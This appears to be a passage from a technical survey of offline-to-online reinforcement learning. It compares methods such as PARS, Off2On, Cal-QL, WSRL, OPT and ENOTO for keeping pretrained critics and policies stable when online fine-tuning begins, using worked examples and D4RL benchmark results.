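The offline advantage of PARS is large only in the mazes, and much of its fine-tuning advantage over RLPD comes from a few very hard tasks. In the two largest mazes, PARS reached 86.5 and 86.4, compared with 8.8 and 40.0 for RLPD. On the other six AntMaze datasets, PARS averaged 98.2 and RLPD 96.3. On Adroit, the whole lead comes from the ball-moving task, where PARS scored 53.8 and RLPD 4.8. Removing the penalty when online learning began made training unstable, so the penalty should stay on.

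Kim, Shin and colleagues tuned PARS over about ten settings per dataset, though a single setting still averaged 78.2 on AntMaze offline. Qiao and colleagues re-ran PARS with Adam and averaged 70.6. They scored 46.6 and 50.8 on the two large mazes, where the original paper reports 84.8 and 83.2. Their critic's learning rate was a third of the original, which may explain part of the difference. New users will probably need to do some tuning.

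Reward scaling with normalisation also helped IQL, whose score rose from 13.3 to 36.6 on antmaze-ultra-play. The penalty added almost nothing there, presumably because IQL never evaluates unseen actions in training. Scaling relies on positive values, because if values were negative, reducing the data's influence on unseen actions would leave their values too high. If negative rewards outweigh positive ones, Kim, Shin and colleagues suggest shifting the rewards until the values are positive.

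### Divergence at high update ratios

Many offline-to-online methods make several updates per environment step, so overestimates can feed back into the critic's targets more times before new data correct them. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in which SAC collected 1,000 random samples and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data. Its value estimates diverged even for recorded state-action pairs, although SAC uses the minimum of two critics to limit overestimation. Longer training without new data led to lower returns afterwards, and the agent could recover only slowly.

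Adding a cloning term during these updates greatly reduced the divergence but did not remove it. Hussing and colleagues conclude that unseen actions probably start the divergence and Adam's momentum amplifies it. In ordinary training at 32 updates per step, values diverged at arbitrary times, not only at the beginning.

Their remedy divides the feature vector from the last hidden layer by its length. The vector then has length 1, so the bound of Ball and colleagues holds without the factor $\sqrt d$, and the last layer has to learn the scale of the values. This change prevented divergence in the test with 1,000 samples. On 15 control tasks, it performed about as well with 8 updates per step as periodically resetting the networks did with 32.

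Layer normalisation can stabilise training but lower returns. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC on Walker2d with very wide critics and 4 updates per step. They stopped any run whose critic loss or values exploded, which happened in 17 of 32 runs with plain critics and none of the 32 with layer normalisation. In the 15 pairs where both versions finished, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, and the comparison leaves out every seed on which the plain critic failed, so it overstates the loss in return for someone who cannot know in advance which runs will fail. Networks of the usual width, 256 units, did not diverge in 24 runs at 16 updates per step. The need for normalisation therefore depends on the size of the network as well as the update ratio.

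Bu and colleagues also found that the early growth of the value estimates predicted which runs would fail, while the share of dormant units (those that hardly respond to any input) did not. Kim, Shin and colleagues had linked the benefit of reward scaling to a fall in dormant units, from over 90% to under 60% on three AntMaze datasets. But some HalfCheetah critics in Bu and colleagues' study kept learning with more than three quarters of their units dormant, so the fall in dormant units may accompany the benefit rather than cause it.

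### Why a normalised critic still needs company

Layer normalisation works well against runaway values but does little to rank actions correctly. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the data contain steering actions near −0.8 and 0.8, each worth about 10. Steering straight ahead, at 0, causes a collision and is worth 3. A smooth network may well estimate its value near 10, because it lies between two good groups. No estimate is extreme, so the bound has no effect, and PARS lowers values only outside the range of the recorded actions. In another task the best action might lie between the two groups, and the network cannot distinguish these cases without data.

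An ensemble can help here if its critics interpolate differently. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that the number of critics hardly mattered for PARS on AntMaze, but that more critics improved results on the locomotion and Adroit tasks. They attribute this to errors between recorded actions. Ball and colleagues found that ensembles generally regularised their critics better than weight decay or dropout. *WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring experience between tasks, combines normalised critics with minimum clipping over an ensemble.

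A second critic does not always help. On one hopping task, Hussing and colleagues got better results with a single critic with normalised features than with two, probably because taking the minimum of the two made the agent too pessimistic. In some other environments, however, a single critic was unstable. They infer that overestimation from choosing among noisy estimates and divergence caused by the optimisation itself are separate problems that both need treatment.

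Normalised critics are therefore a sensible default for an offline-to-online run, and they may allow 4 to 10 critics where minimum clipping alone needed hundreds. However, if normalisation keeps every critic's estimate between $-B$ and $B$, their standard deviation cannot exceed $B$, so disagreement eventually stops growing with distance from the data. A penalty multiplier tuned on plain critics may then be too weak, so the comparison of disagreement with realised returns is worth repeating after adding normalisation to an existing ensemble.

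## Starting online learning without losing the pretrained policy

A pretrained agent can lose much of its skill soon after online learning starts, because the critic has to rate states and actions that are not in the dataset. It can rate them too high or too low. Either error can ruin the policy, and correcting one can make the other worse.

### The first thousand steps

Suppose SAC continues training a pretrained actor and critic on HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and makes one update per step. The actor may already move away from the dataset in its first episode, because an offline agent often behaves differently from the policy that collected its data. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a CQL agent that learns to run even though its dataset contains only random movements.

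New states make the critic's targets unreliable. Suppose the pretrained policy's preferred action earns 1 point and leads to an unfamiliar state whose true value is 40. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct target is 40.6. If the critic values the new state at 60, the target is 60.4, and the actor learns to return to that state and drift further from the data. If the critic values it at 15, the target is 15.9. The preferred action's value may then fall below that of an alternative the critic values at 30, and the actor stops choosing a good action. In both cases the policy changes, so the next episode reaches more new states.

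Acting online corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. The agent tries the actions it overrates but avoids those it underrates, so it collects little evidence that could raise the low estimates.

How fast the errors spread depends on which transitions the critic trains on. With batches of 256 drawn only from new data, the critic trains on each new transition 256 times on average during the first thousand updates. If the program instead pools the new data with a million old transitions and samples uniformly, those updates include only about 128 draws of new data, so the critic doesn't train on most of the episode during them.

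Lee and colleagues trained an agent with CQL on halfcheetah-medium, then fine-tuned it with SAC. Training on new data alone cut the average return from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Sampling uniformly from the offline and new data avoided the initial drop, but learning was slow and the final performance was lower. They attribute the drop to bootstrapping from unfamiliar state-action pairs. The return alone is not enough to tell whether the critic's value estimates were too high or too low, and a CQL critic's estimates are deliberately low when fine-tuning starts.

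### When the new critic is too optimistic

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of optimism by pairing one pretrained CQL policy with each of two critics. One was CQL's own pessimistic critic. They trained the other from scratch with fitted Q evaluation, which evaluates the same policy on the same data using ordinary TD targets and no penalty. They then fine-tuned both pairs with SAC.

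On random HalfCheetah data, which cover the actions widely, the unpenalised and pessimistic critics gave similar results. On medium-expert data, the agent with the unpenalised critic lost its pretrained policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point, while the agent with the pessimistic critic kept its skill. Both agents started with the same policy, so the difference came from the critic. Lee and colleagues explain that early online states differ only slightly from recorded ones, so the pessimism learned offline carries over to them and discourages unfamiliar actions.

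In million-step runs comparing pessimistic and non-pessimistic ensembles, final performance was similar on most HalfCheetah datasets, and the pessimistic start did noticeably better on random data. However, continuing the CQL penalty during fine-tuning stopped the HalfCheetah agents from improving. Lee and colleagues therefore start with pessimistic critics but train them online with SAC's ordinary loss, so that the pessimism fades as new data arrive. They acknowledge that dropping the penalty can cause some early instability on narrow datasets.

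### Averaged agents and balanced replay

A single CQL critic can still overrate a particular unfamiliar action. The method of Lee and colleagues, which later papers call Off2On, trains several complete CQL agents independently, five for locomotion and four for robot manipulation. At the switch it merges them into one agent with the averages

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Q_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\big) - \mu^2,$$

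where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of agent $i$'s action. If four critics rate a bad action at 4 and the fifth rates it at 14, the average is 6. The method makes no use of disagreement. All its pessimism comes from CQL, and averaging only dilutes the errors of individual critics.

Averaging the actors can also produce a bad action. In the earlier example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, half the agents might steer at −0.8 and half at 0.8. The averaged policy would then have a mean of 0, which steers straight into the obstacle, though the formula also gives it a large standard deviation of at least 0.8.

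The second component, balanced replay, chooses which old transitions the critic should still train on:

1. A small network learns to estimate how much more common a state-action pair is in the new data than in the old, $w(s,a) = d^{\text{on}}(s,a)/d^{\text{off}}(s,a)$.
2. The program samples each transition, old or new, with a probability proportional to $w^{1/T}$, scaled so that old transitions average 1. With $T = 5$, a pair that is 32 times as common online gets an unscaled weight of only 2, which prevents a few transitions from dominating the batches.
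3. The first 1,000 new transitions start with a priority high enough to fill half or three quarters of a batch. With a million old transitions at priority 1, a half share requires a priority of 1,000.
4. After an update, each transition in the batch receives its estimated priority.

The sampling adapts to the dataset. On random Walker2d data, old transitions soon dropped out of the batches because the improving policy no longer did anything similar. On medium-expert data, the critic kept training on the expert transitions.

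In the component tests, an ensemble with uniform sampling improved slowly on random Walker2d data, and one that used only new data was unstable. Results improved as the number of agents rose from one to two to five. On medium-expert data, the averaged critic was better than a single critic at rating the agent's own actions above random actions in the same states, though this is a fairly easy test. The manipulation tasks used camera images, rewarded only success, and had random movements in half of their data. Both components were necessary in most cases on these tasks, and the agent still took about 200 episodes to recover its initial score.

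Later comparisons confirm that the method does not reliably prevent a drop. In *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues re-ran it for 100,000 online steps on 12 locomotion datasets. Its average score rose from 48.4 to 75.9, but its score on hopper-medium-expert fell from 112.0 to 60.2.

### Biased values and poor rankings

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the critic's estimates. They ran pretrained policies with some noise, computed the resulting returns, and measured the relative error $(Q_{\text{estimated}} - Q_{\text{true}})/Q_{\text{true}}$. They then subtracted the corresponding error for a SAC agent trained online to a similar level. By this measure, CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated, although both are designed to be conservative, and EDAC underestimated substantially.

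Because SAC's estimation error is subtracted from CQL's, a positive difference does not establish that CQL's estimates exceeded the true returns. If SAC's estimates are 20% too low and CQL's are 5% too low, CQL appears to overestimate by 15 percentage points. The difference does show how far a critic is from what online training would produce, which is relevant to the switch to online learning.

They also measured how well the critics ranked state-action pairs, using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. All three offline methods ranked pairs clearly worse than online SAC did. But the pairs came from short stretches of the same episode, so the test mostly compares different moments. The actor needs the critic to rank different actions in the same state, and the critics could be better or worse at that.

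SO2 makes two changes to SAC with a critic ensemble. It adds random noise to the next action in the target, so that the critic's estimates cannot depend on a narrow peak at one action. It also makes ten updates after each new transition, so that inherited errors disappear sooner. Each critic has its own target, and the actor maximises the lowest estimate. The table gives scores on Walker2d after 100,000 online steps, with four seeds.

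| Dataset | SO2 (noise 0.3, ten updates) | Noise 0.15 | One update |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 62.9 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| medium | 107.6 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| medium-replay | 98.2 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| medium-expert | 112.9 | 110.6 | 103.7 |

Most of the benefit of using ten updates instead of one is on the random data. On the other three datasets, it raised the average score by about 8 points. More noise did not improve results, as a noise setting of 0.45 gave a score of 22.9 on the random data.

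SO2 averaged 98.9 over the 12 locomotion datasets after fine-tuning, compared with 75.9 for Off2On. But SO2 started from stronger agents, which averaged 76.1 before fine-tuning, so it gained fewer points than Off2On did. A fairer test added SO2's two changes to Off2On and raised Off2On's final average from 75.9 to 88.6. Even with these changes, SO2's value estimates on walker2d-medium were still 22 points too high on average after 100,000 steps in the measurements by Guo and colleagues described earlier.

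### Smoothing the critic around the data

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, prepare the critic for new states before it meets them. Their method, RO2O, trains ten critics with the loss

$$L_i = L_{\text{TD},i} + \eta_1 \big(Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(\hat s,a)\big)^2 + \eta_2\, L_{\text{OOD},i},$$

where $\hat s$ is a slightly altered copy of a recorded state. The middle term makes the critic give similar values to similar states, and in practice the method applies it to the critic with the largest difference. The last term lowers the estimate for the actor's choice in the altered state by a multiple of the critics' disagreement. A similar smoothness term keeps the actor's choices in $s$ and $\hat s$ close together.

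On locomotion tasks, the critics share a minimum-clipped target, and the actor maximises their minimum. For AntMaze, Wen and colleagues use independent targets because they found shared ones too pessimistic there. They present keeping the same loss after the switch to online learning as an advantage, but they also report that the online target in AntMaze uses the highest of the critics' estimates to encourage exploration, so training does change at least there.

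Smoothness may be able to replace some of the critics. In offline training on hopper-medium, RO2O scored 105.0 with ten critics, while SAC-N scored 100.3 with 500. Over 250,000 online steps, RO2O generally improved faster than IQL, Cal-QL and three other methods, although its scores fluctuated in the large mazes.

An ablation on walker2d-medium and hopper-medium removed RO2O's loss terms one at a time. Without the penalty on unfamiliar actions, the critics diverged during offline training. That penalty hardly mattered online, where the two smoothness terms still improved results and reduced their variation. The ablation used only three seeds, and performance was sensitive to the weight of the actor's smoothness term. RO2O took 21.8 seconds per thousand training steps, compared with 7.8 for plain SAC with ten critics.

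For linear critics, Wen and colleagues prove that the smoothness term reduces the calculated uncertainty for every state-action pair. The term adds no observations, so the reduction comes from the assumption that neighbouring states have similar values. This assumption can be wrong in a maze where a small difference decides between success and failure, which they give as one reason for the fluctuations. The altered states also lie within 0.01 of the recorded ones in the settings they tested, while an online agent may travel much further.

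### Keeping the penalty from going too far

Pessimism keeps the critic from overestimating actions, but too much of it leaves the critic's values far too low. Suppose the pretrained policy's action has a true value of 50, but CQL has pushed its estimate down to 10. Early in fine-tuning, the agent tries a worse action with a true value of 20. New data correctly raise that action's estimate towards 20, so it now ranks above the better action. The actor switches to it and performance drops, even though the critic has not overestimated either action.

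Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits how far CQL's penalty can push. It changes the penalty to

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[\max(Q(s,a),\, V_{\text{ref}}(s))] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\big),$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, normally the one that collected the data. Once an estimate falls below $V_{\text{ref}}$, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing. If the reference policy is worth 30 in the example, the penalty cannot push the good action's estimate below 30, and a newly discovered action worth 20 does not overtake it. The limit applies only to the penalty, so a low TD target can still pull an estimate below the reference value.

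Cal-QL estimates $V_{\text{ref}}$ from recorded returns, so it needs episodes with known outcomes. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng et al., 2024) uses CQL instead on the locomotion datasets because their episodes do not end in a terminal state, which leaves their full returns unknown.

The results depend strongly on the task. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods after 300,000 online steps, with ten seeds. Cal-QL averaged 83.9 over six AntMaze datasets, while SPOT, which keeps the policy near the data, averaged 77.6. On four Adroit datasets consisting partly of imitated demonstrations, Cal-QL scored about zero, while SPOT scored 50.1. On nine locomotion datasets, Cal-QL averaged 65.2, while TD3 without a penalty, starting from a TD3+BC agent,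 averaged 83.6. Shin and colleagues attribute the Adroit failure to Cal-QL's remaining conservatism on poor data.

Cal-QL can learn quickly online even when its offline score is low. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, it scored between 0 and 1.3 on the medium and large mazes before fine-tuning and then improved rapidly, though it still did not do well in the large ones.

### The downward spiral

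Low values are most harmful when fine-tuning uses no offline data. Zhou and colleagues studied this setting because continued training on a very large dataset takes a lot of compute and can slow improvement. On the D4RL task kitchen-partial, they fine-tuned agents pretrained with CQL, IQL and Cal-QL on new transitions only. The success rates of CQL and IQL dropped to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also dropped and then recovered, but the agent had difficulty improving beyond its pretrained level. Zhou and colleagues call a drop that the agent can recover from "unlearning", and a drop so severe that recovery becomes almost impossible "forgetting".

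They describe the cause as a "downward spiral". In the first online batches, many next states and actions are unfamiliar, and conservative pretraining has given such pairs low values. These values enter the targets, so the updates lower the estimates for the pairs that the agent has just visited. Those lower estimates enter the next targets. If every next action is underrated by 1 point more than the actions in the batch, the error follows

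$$e_{k+1} = \gamma\,(e_k - 1),$$

and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it settles at −99, the mirror image of the overestimation calculated at the start. Continuing the CQL penalty makes this worse, because it keeps lowering the values of actions that the few new episodes do not contain. By the time the estimates recover, the actor has already learned from the bad ones.

To see what offline data prevent, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL on kitchen-partial with 0, 5, 10 or 25% offline data in each batch. Performance fell as the share decreased. The critic's average estimate on the offline data diverged and its TD error there grew, while its TD error on the new data remained small at every share. Monitoring only the loss on online batches would therefore miss the problem, so a few thousand old transitions are worth keeping for evaluation even if the critic does not train on them.

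A growing error on old data is not harmful in itself, since an agent can safely forget parts of a maze that it no longer visits. Estimates on the agent's own new data also sank at the start of fine-tuning, for CQL, IQL and Cal-QL on different Kitchen datasets, and this is stronger evidence for the spiral. IQL's decline is harder to explain by conservative pretraining, because IQL does not push down the values of unseen actions.

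Zhang and colleagues found CQL's values too high, which seems to contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues measured the error relative to online SAC before fine-tuning, on locomotion tasks with rewards at every step, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured changes during fine-tuning on tasks with long sequences of goals. Both findings can be right, so knowing which offline method was used is not enough to predict the direction of the error. Comparing value estimates with realised returns in the first online episodes would show the direction directly.

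### A warm-up with the frozen policy

The remedy of Zhou and colleagues, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), adds a short phase before training resumes:

1. Copy the pretrained actor and critics, and start with an empty buffer.
2. Let the frozen actor collect 5,000 steps without updating any network.
3. Train with SAC, without a conservative penalty, on this growing buffer. Use ten critics with layer normalisation, and take the minimum of two random critics in the target, as in REDQ.
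4. Make four critic updates and one actor update per step.

The frozen policy mostly visits states that resemble the offline data, where the critic's values are less pessimistic, so the first targets are more reliable. High-frequency updates then adjust the critic to the new data before the policy changes much. In AntMaze, WSRL, like RO2O, uses the highest target among the ten critics instead of the minimum of two, because those tasks seem to need more optimism.

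WSRL learned faster and reached higher scores than the other methods on seven tasks when no method kept offline data. It also matched or outperformed methods that kept the data, including RLPD, which trains from scratch using the dataset. The comparison with RLPD is relevant to whether pretraining a critic is worthwhile, because RLPD had outperformed Cal-QL fine-tuning on three tasks.

Several variants tested why the warm-up works.

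| Change to the warm-up | Result |
|---|---|
| None at all | Worse or much more variable on three tasks |
| Random actions instead of the frozen policy | Little or no better than no warm-up on two Kitchen tasks |
| 5,000 random transitions from the dataset instead | Similar on Adroit, slightly worse in Kitchen, much worse in AntMaze |
| Whole dataset in the buffer | No advantage, and slightly slower later |
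| 1,000 steps | Sometimes unstable or a lower final score |
| 20,000 steps | Slower improvement on kitchen-mixed |

The data in the buffer must come from situations that the pretrained policy will meet. A random sample of a maze dataset includes many places off the policy's route. Random actions fail too, which rules out the simpler explanation that any full buffer prevents overfitting to the first few transitions.

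WSRL does not eliminate the initial drop in performance. When evaluated every 2,000 steps, it still dipped after the warm-up, but it recovered much faster than CQL or Cal-QL. Training the critic for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps with the actor frozen only postponed the dip until the actor started to change. Zhou and colleagues argue that no method can avoid such drops on every task, because a tiny change in an action may turn success into failure.

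In one experiment, a Franka robot arm had to insert a plastic block into a frame. After Cal-QL pretraining on about 17,000 transitions, it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of fine-tuning, including an 11-minute warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a robot learning system based on RLPD, used the same dataset without pretraining and succeeded in none of 20 trials after 50 minutes. Human interventions had helped to collect the dataset, and Zhou and colleagues note that SERL needs over an hour for this task without such help. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of a good starting policy.

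The same dependence explains where WSRL fails. On the Adroit ball-moving task, the pretrained agents scored about zero and WSRL learned nothing. On kitchen-complete, Cal-QL reached only 15% offline and WSRL also did poorly. In the ablations, copying the pretrained actor was crucial in Kitchen, while copying the critic clearly helped in AntMaze, where the datasets are broad enough to train a good one. On three Kitchen tasks, it made little difference whether the critic came from CQL, IQL or Cal-QL. Using Cal-QL instead of SAC after the warm-up made learning much slower.

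### Rebuilding the critic before the switch

WSRL repairs the old critic with new data. In *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) repair it before the agent acts. They describe two ways a pretrained actor and critic may not fit an online algorithm. The critic may have learned pessimistic values, which jump when training switches to ordinary targets. The actor may have learned partly by imitation, so that its most likely action is not the one the critic rates highest, and the first updates pull it away from a good action.

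Luo and colleagues' method first re-evaluates the frozen offline policy on the dataset with the online algorithm's critic loss, without pessimistic penalties. This is essentially the fitted Q evaluation that Lee and colleagues had tested. The results were also similar: when Luo and colleagues trained SAC and TD3 actors with the re-evaluated critic alone, performance fell sharply and did not recover, whether or not the critic kept learning. Removing pessimism from the values is therefore not enough to start online learning safely.

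The missing step is to align the critic with the actor. In SAC, an optimal policy satisfies $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so differences in log-probability correspond to differences in value. Luo and colleagues take the offline policy's most likely action $\dot a$ as an anchor and limit every other estimate to

$$Q'(s,a) = \min\Big(Q(s,\dot a) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{off}}(\dot a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{off}}(a\mid s)},\; Q(s,a)\Big).$$

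Suppose the anchor has a value of 10, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the policy gives another action a probability density 55 times lower. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the limit for that action is about $10 - 0.5 \times 4 = 8$. The alignment would lower a critic estimate of 12 to 8 but leave an estimate of 6 unchanged. A further loss term keeps the anchor at its old value, so the alignment does not bring values overall back down. For TD3, whose actor outputs a single action, the limit depends on the distance from that action instead.

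Training was stable with the aligned critic. The method assumes that the offline policy's action probabilities are a reliable guide to the actions' values. If a better action has a low probability because the dataset rarely contained it, alignment lowers its value estimate too, and the agent has to learn its value online.

During fine-tuning, the method also keeps the actor close to the best policy found so far and updates that reference when an evaluation finds a better one. These evaluations are no burden in simulation but require additional episodes on a robot. On the locomotion tasks, the method improved more steadily than the methods it was compared with. Off2On sometimes finished higher, but often after a severe initial drop. The main comparison includes only two AntMaze datasets, both from the smallest maze. On umaze-diverse, the SAC version rose from 43.8 to 79.8 over 200,000 steps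 and the TD3 version from 38.4 to 52.2, while Cal-QL rose from 23.8 to 71.2.

Shin and colleagues leave the old critic as it is and train a second one for online use. Their method, online pre-training (OPT), lets the frozen policy collect 25,000 steps and then makes 50,000 updates to a new critic, with weights $\psi$, on both old and new data. The loss is

$$L(\psi) = L_{\text{off}}(\psi) + L_{\text{on}}\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{off}}(\psi)\big).$$

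The second term takes a trial gradient step on the old data and measures the critic's error on the new data afterwards. Minimising it favours weights from which learning on old data also reduces the error on new data. Once this phase ends, both critics continue to learn, and the actor maximises

$$(1-\kappa)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \kappa\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,a).$$

In AntMaze the weight $\kappa$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the actor relies on the old critic at first and gradually shifts to the new one. For random datasets, where the improving policy soon has little in common with the data, the new critic gets most of the weight from the start. The method averages the two critics and ignores how much they differ, so it does not use them to estimate uncertainty.

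The table gives average scores after 300,000 online steps, including the 25,000 with the frozen policy.

| Tasks | Base method | Without OPT | With OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 9 datasets | TD3 | 83.6 | 104.3 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | SPOT | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Adroit, 4 datasets | SPOT | 50.1 | 77.3 |
| Locomotion, 9 datasets | RLPD with an offline phase | 98.6 | 102.1 |

Almost half of the gain over TD3 comes from walker2d-random, where the score rose from 0.1 to 88.0. OPT also uses balanced replay, which may account for part of the improvement. OPT added only 3.5 points to RLPD, which already has an ensemble and frequent updates, so the second critic seems most useful when the base method has few other safeguards.

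The ablations support both adding a new critic and preparing it. Training the old critic in the same way, without adding a new one, gave lower scores on the locomotion tasks, especially with random data. An unprepared new critic disrupted the policy early on, and one prepared only on the frozen policy's data sometimes did even worse. The gradual handover mattered mainly in large mazes. On antmaze-large-play, the rising weight scored 78.2, while a constant weight of 0.5 scored 59.2 and varied widely between seeds.

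OPT runs its frozen policy for five times as many steps as WSRL. In locomotion tests from about 6,000 to 100,000 steps, more data helped up to roughly 25,000 but not beyond. WSRL already performed worse on one task at 20,000, probably because those transitions stay in a buffer with no other old data and slow the learning of new behaviour. The right number of steps therefore depends on whether the data are for recalibrating an existing critic, which a few thousand steps can do, or for training a new one, which takes more.

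## Loosening pessimism and using disagreement to explore

During offline training, a pessimistic penalty keeps the actor away from actions that the data hardly cover. The same penalty discourages the agent from trying these actions online, even though it would learn most from trying them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

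In the earlier example, five critics estimated the value of an unseen action at 12, 4, 9, 15 and 5, and of a seen action at 8, 7.5, 8.2, 7.8 and 8. An agent that maximises the minimum estimate compares 4 with 7.5 and takes the seen action. If the unseen action is really worth 11, this choice gathers little evidence that could correct the underestimate. If it is really worth 3, the caution is right, but the agent cannot distinguish the two cases from the estimates alone.

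### Loosening the penalty on one set of estimates

The table shows several rules applied to these ten estimates. The rules are ordered from most pessimistic to most optimistic for the unseen action. As before, $\bar Q$ is the critics' mean and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

| Rule | Formula | Unseen | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of all critics | $\min_i Q_i$ | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Lower confidence bound, $\beta = 1$ | $\bar Q - \sigma$ | 4.9 | 7.7 |
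| Average minimum over all pairs | $\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\min(Q_i, Q_j)$ | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Lower confidence bound, $\beta = 0.25$ | $\bar Q - 0.25\,\sigma$ | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Mean | $\bar Q$ | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Upper confidence bound, $\kappa = 1$ | $\bar Q + \sigma$ | 13.1 | 8.1 |

The first three rules prefer the seen action and the last three prefer the unseen one. The upper confidence bound adds disagreement as an exploration bonus instead of subtracting it as a penalty. In this example, the agent would try the unseen action based on the mean alone. The bonus can change the choice when the unseen action has the lower mean. If all five of its estimates were 2 points lower, its mean would be 7.0 and the agent would need the bonus to try it.

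A shrinking multiplier moves through these rules over time. With a linear schedule,

$$\beta_t = \beta_0\Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big),$$

the preference changes when $\beta_t$ falls below 0.28. If the estimates stay as they are, that happens 72% of the way through a schedule that starts at $\beta_0 = 1$. A schedule that starts at 4, one of MSG's usual multipliers, reaches it only after 93% of the online steps, which leaves little time to use what the agent discovers.

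A bonus in the critic target compounds from step to step, as a penalty does, although theoretical methods for small problems put it there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes LCB-Q, a pessimistic form of Q-learning, as the offline counterpart of the optimistic Q-UCB. In these theoretical methods, the bonus shrinks as the agent gathers samples, but neural critics may keep disagreeing after many visits. It is therefore safer to use the bonus only for choosing which action to try.

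### What each step of ENOTO added

In *ENOTO*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2023) loosened pessimism in stages. They pretrained agents for a million steps on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, then fine-tuned them for 250,000 online steps.

They first used ten critics instead of two in both phases. With two critics, an agent that kept CQL's penalty online was stable but improved slowly, and one that switched from CQL to SAC became unstable as its value estimates swung widely. With ten critics and the minimum of their estimates in the target, the agent could drop CQL's penalty at the switch without a collapse in the average score. It also chose a wider range of actions than CQL did. HalfCheetah didn't need the extra critics, since the plain switch to SAC worked best there. Hopper-medium-expert remained difficult for nearly every method, and only Cal-QL kept its offline performance there.

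The second step changed the online target. Zhao and colleagues compared five rules:

| Online target | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum of all ten | Stable everywhere, but slow on HalfCheetah and Walker2d |
| Mean of all ten | Excellent on HalfCheetah, unstable on Hopper and Walker2d |
| Randomly weighted average | Much like the mean |
| Minimum of a random pair | Fast on most datasets, slightly unstable on hopper-medium-replay |
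| Average minimum over all pairs | Similar, with somewhat better stability |

They chose the last rule. The minimum of a pair lies about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean under the Gaussian approximation given earlier, and the minimum of ten lies about 1.6 below, so the best online target kept roughly a third of the penalty. Removing the whole penalty helped only on HalfCheetah.

The third step added exploration. Picking one critic to follow, as in bootstrapped DQN, made little difference. Optimistic actor-critic (OAC), which explores by an upper confidence bound, did best on Hopper but improved slowly on the other two robots. SUNRISE had the highest overall return, and ENOTO uses it. SUNRISE gives uncertain targets less weight in training and chooses actions using an upper confidence bound. The comparison does not separate these two parts, so some of the gain may come from more careful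 training rather than from exploration.

Putting the offline data into the online buffer slowed ENOTO down. In AntMaze, ENOTO extended another offline method, LAPO. The ensemble helped mainly in the large mazes, because LAPO with two critics already came close to solving the smaller ones.

### BOORL and the case against both bounds

Hu and colleagues argue that an agent should act on neither the lower nor the upper bound when it switches from offline to online learning. Their proofs use two small bandit problems in which the dataset contains hundreds of pulls of arm 1 and typically a single pull of arm 2.

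In the first problem, arm 1 gives a reward of 2, while arm 2 gives either 2.1 or 0 with equal probability and so averages 1.05. If the only recorded pull of arm 2 gave 2.1, an agent using the upper confidence bound selects arm 2 first and receives 0.95 less on average than it would from arm 1, even though the dataset is large.

In the second example, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, and arm 2 gives 4 or 0, for an average of 2. If the recorded pull of arm 2 gave 0, an agent that uses the lower confidence bound chooses arm 1. It learns nothing about arm 2 by pulling arm 1, so it repeats the mistake indefinitely and loses 1 point per step on average.

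Their alternative is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one plausible set of values from its current belief, takes the action that is best under that draw, and updates the belief with the result. It therefore tries each action about as often as it believes that action to be the best. For problems with linear structure, Hu and colleagues bound the expected total loss over $T$ online steps after training on $N$ recorded ones:

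$$\text{regret} \le c\,\sqrt{d^3H^3\iota}\,\Big(\sqrt{N/C + T} - \sqrt{N/C}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $H$ is the episode length, $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor and $c$ is a constant. $C$ is larger when the data cover good policies poorly. With $N/C = 10{,}000$ and $T = 100$, the bracket is 0.5, compared with 10 without offline data. The bound limits the early loss when the data are good and grows only with the square root of $T$ in the long run. It applies to the average loss over the problems that the agent considers plausible. Hu and colleagues note that no strategy can avoid the dilemma in the worst case.

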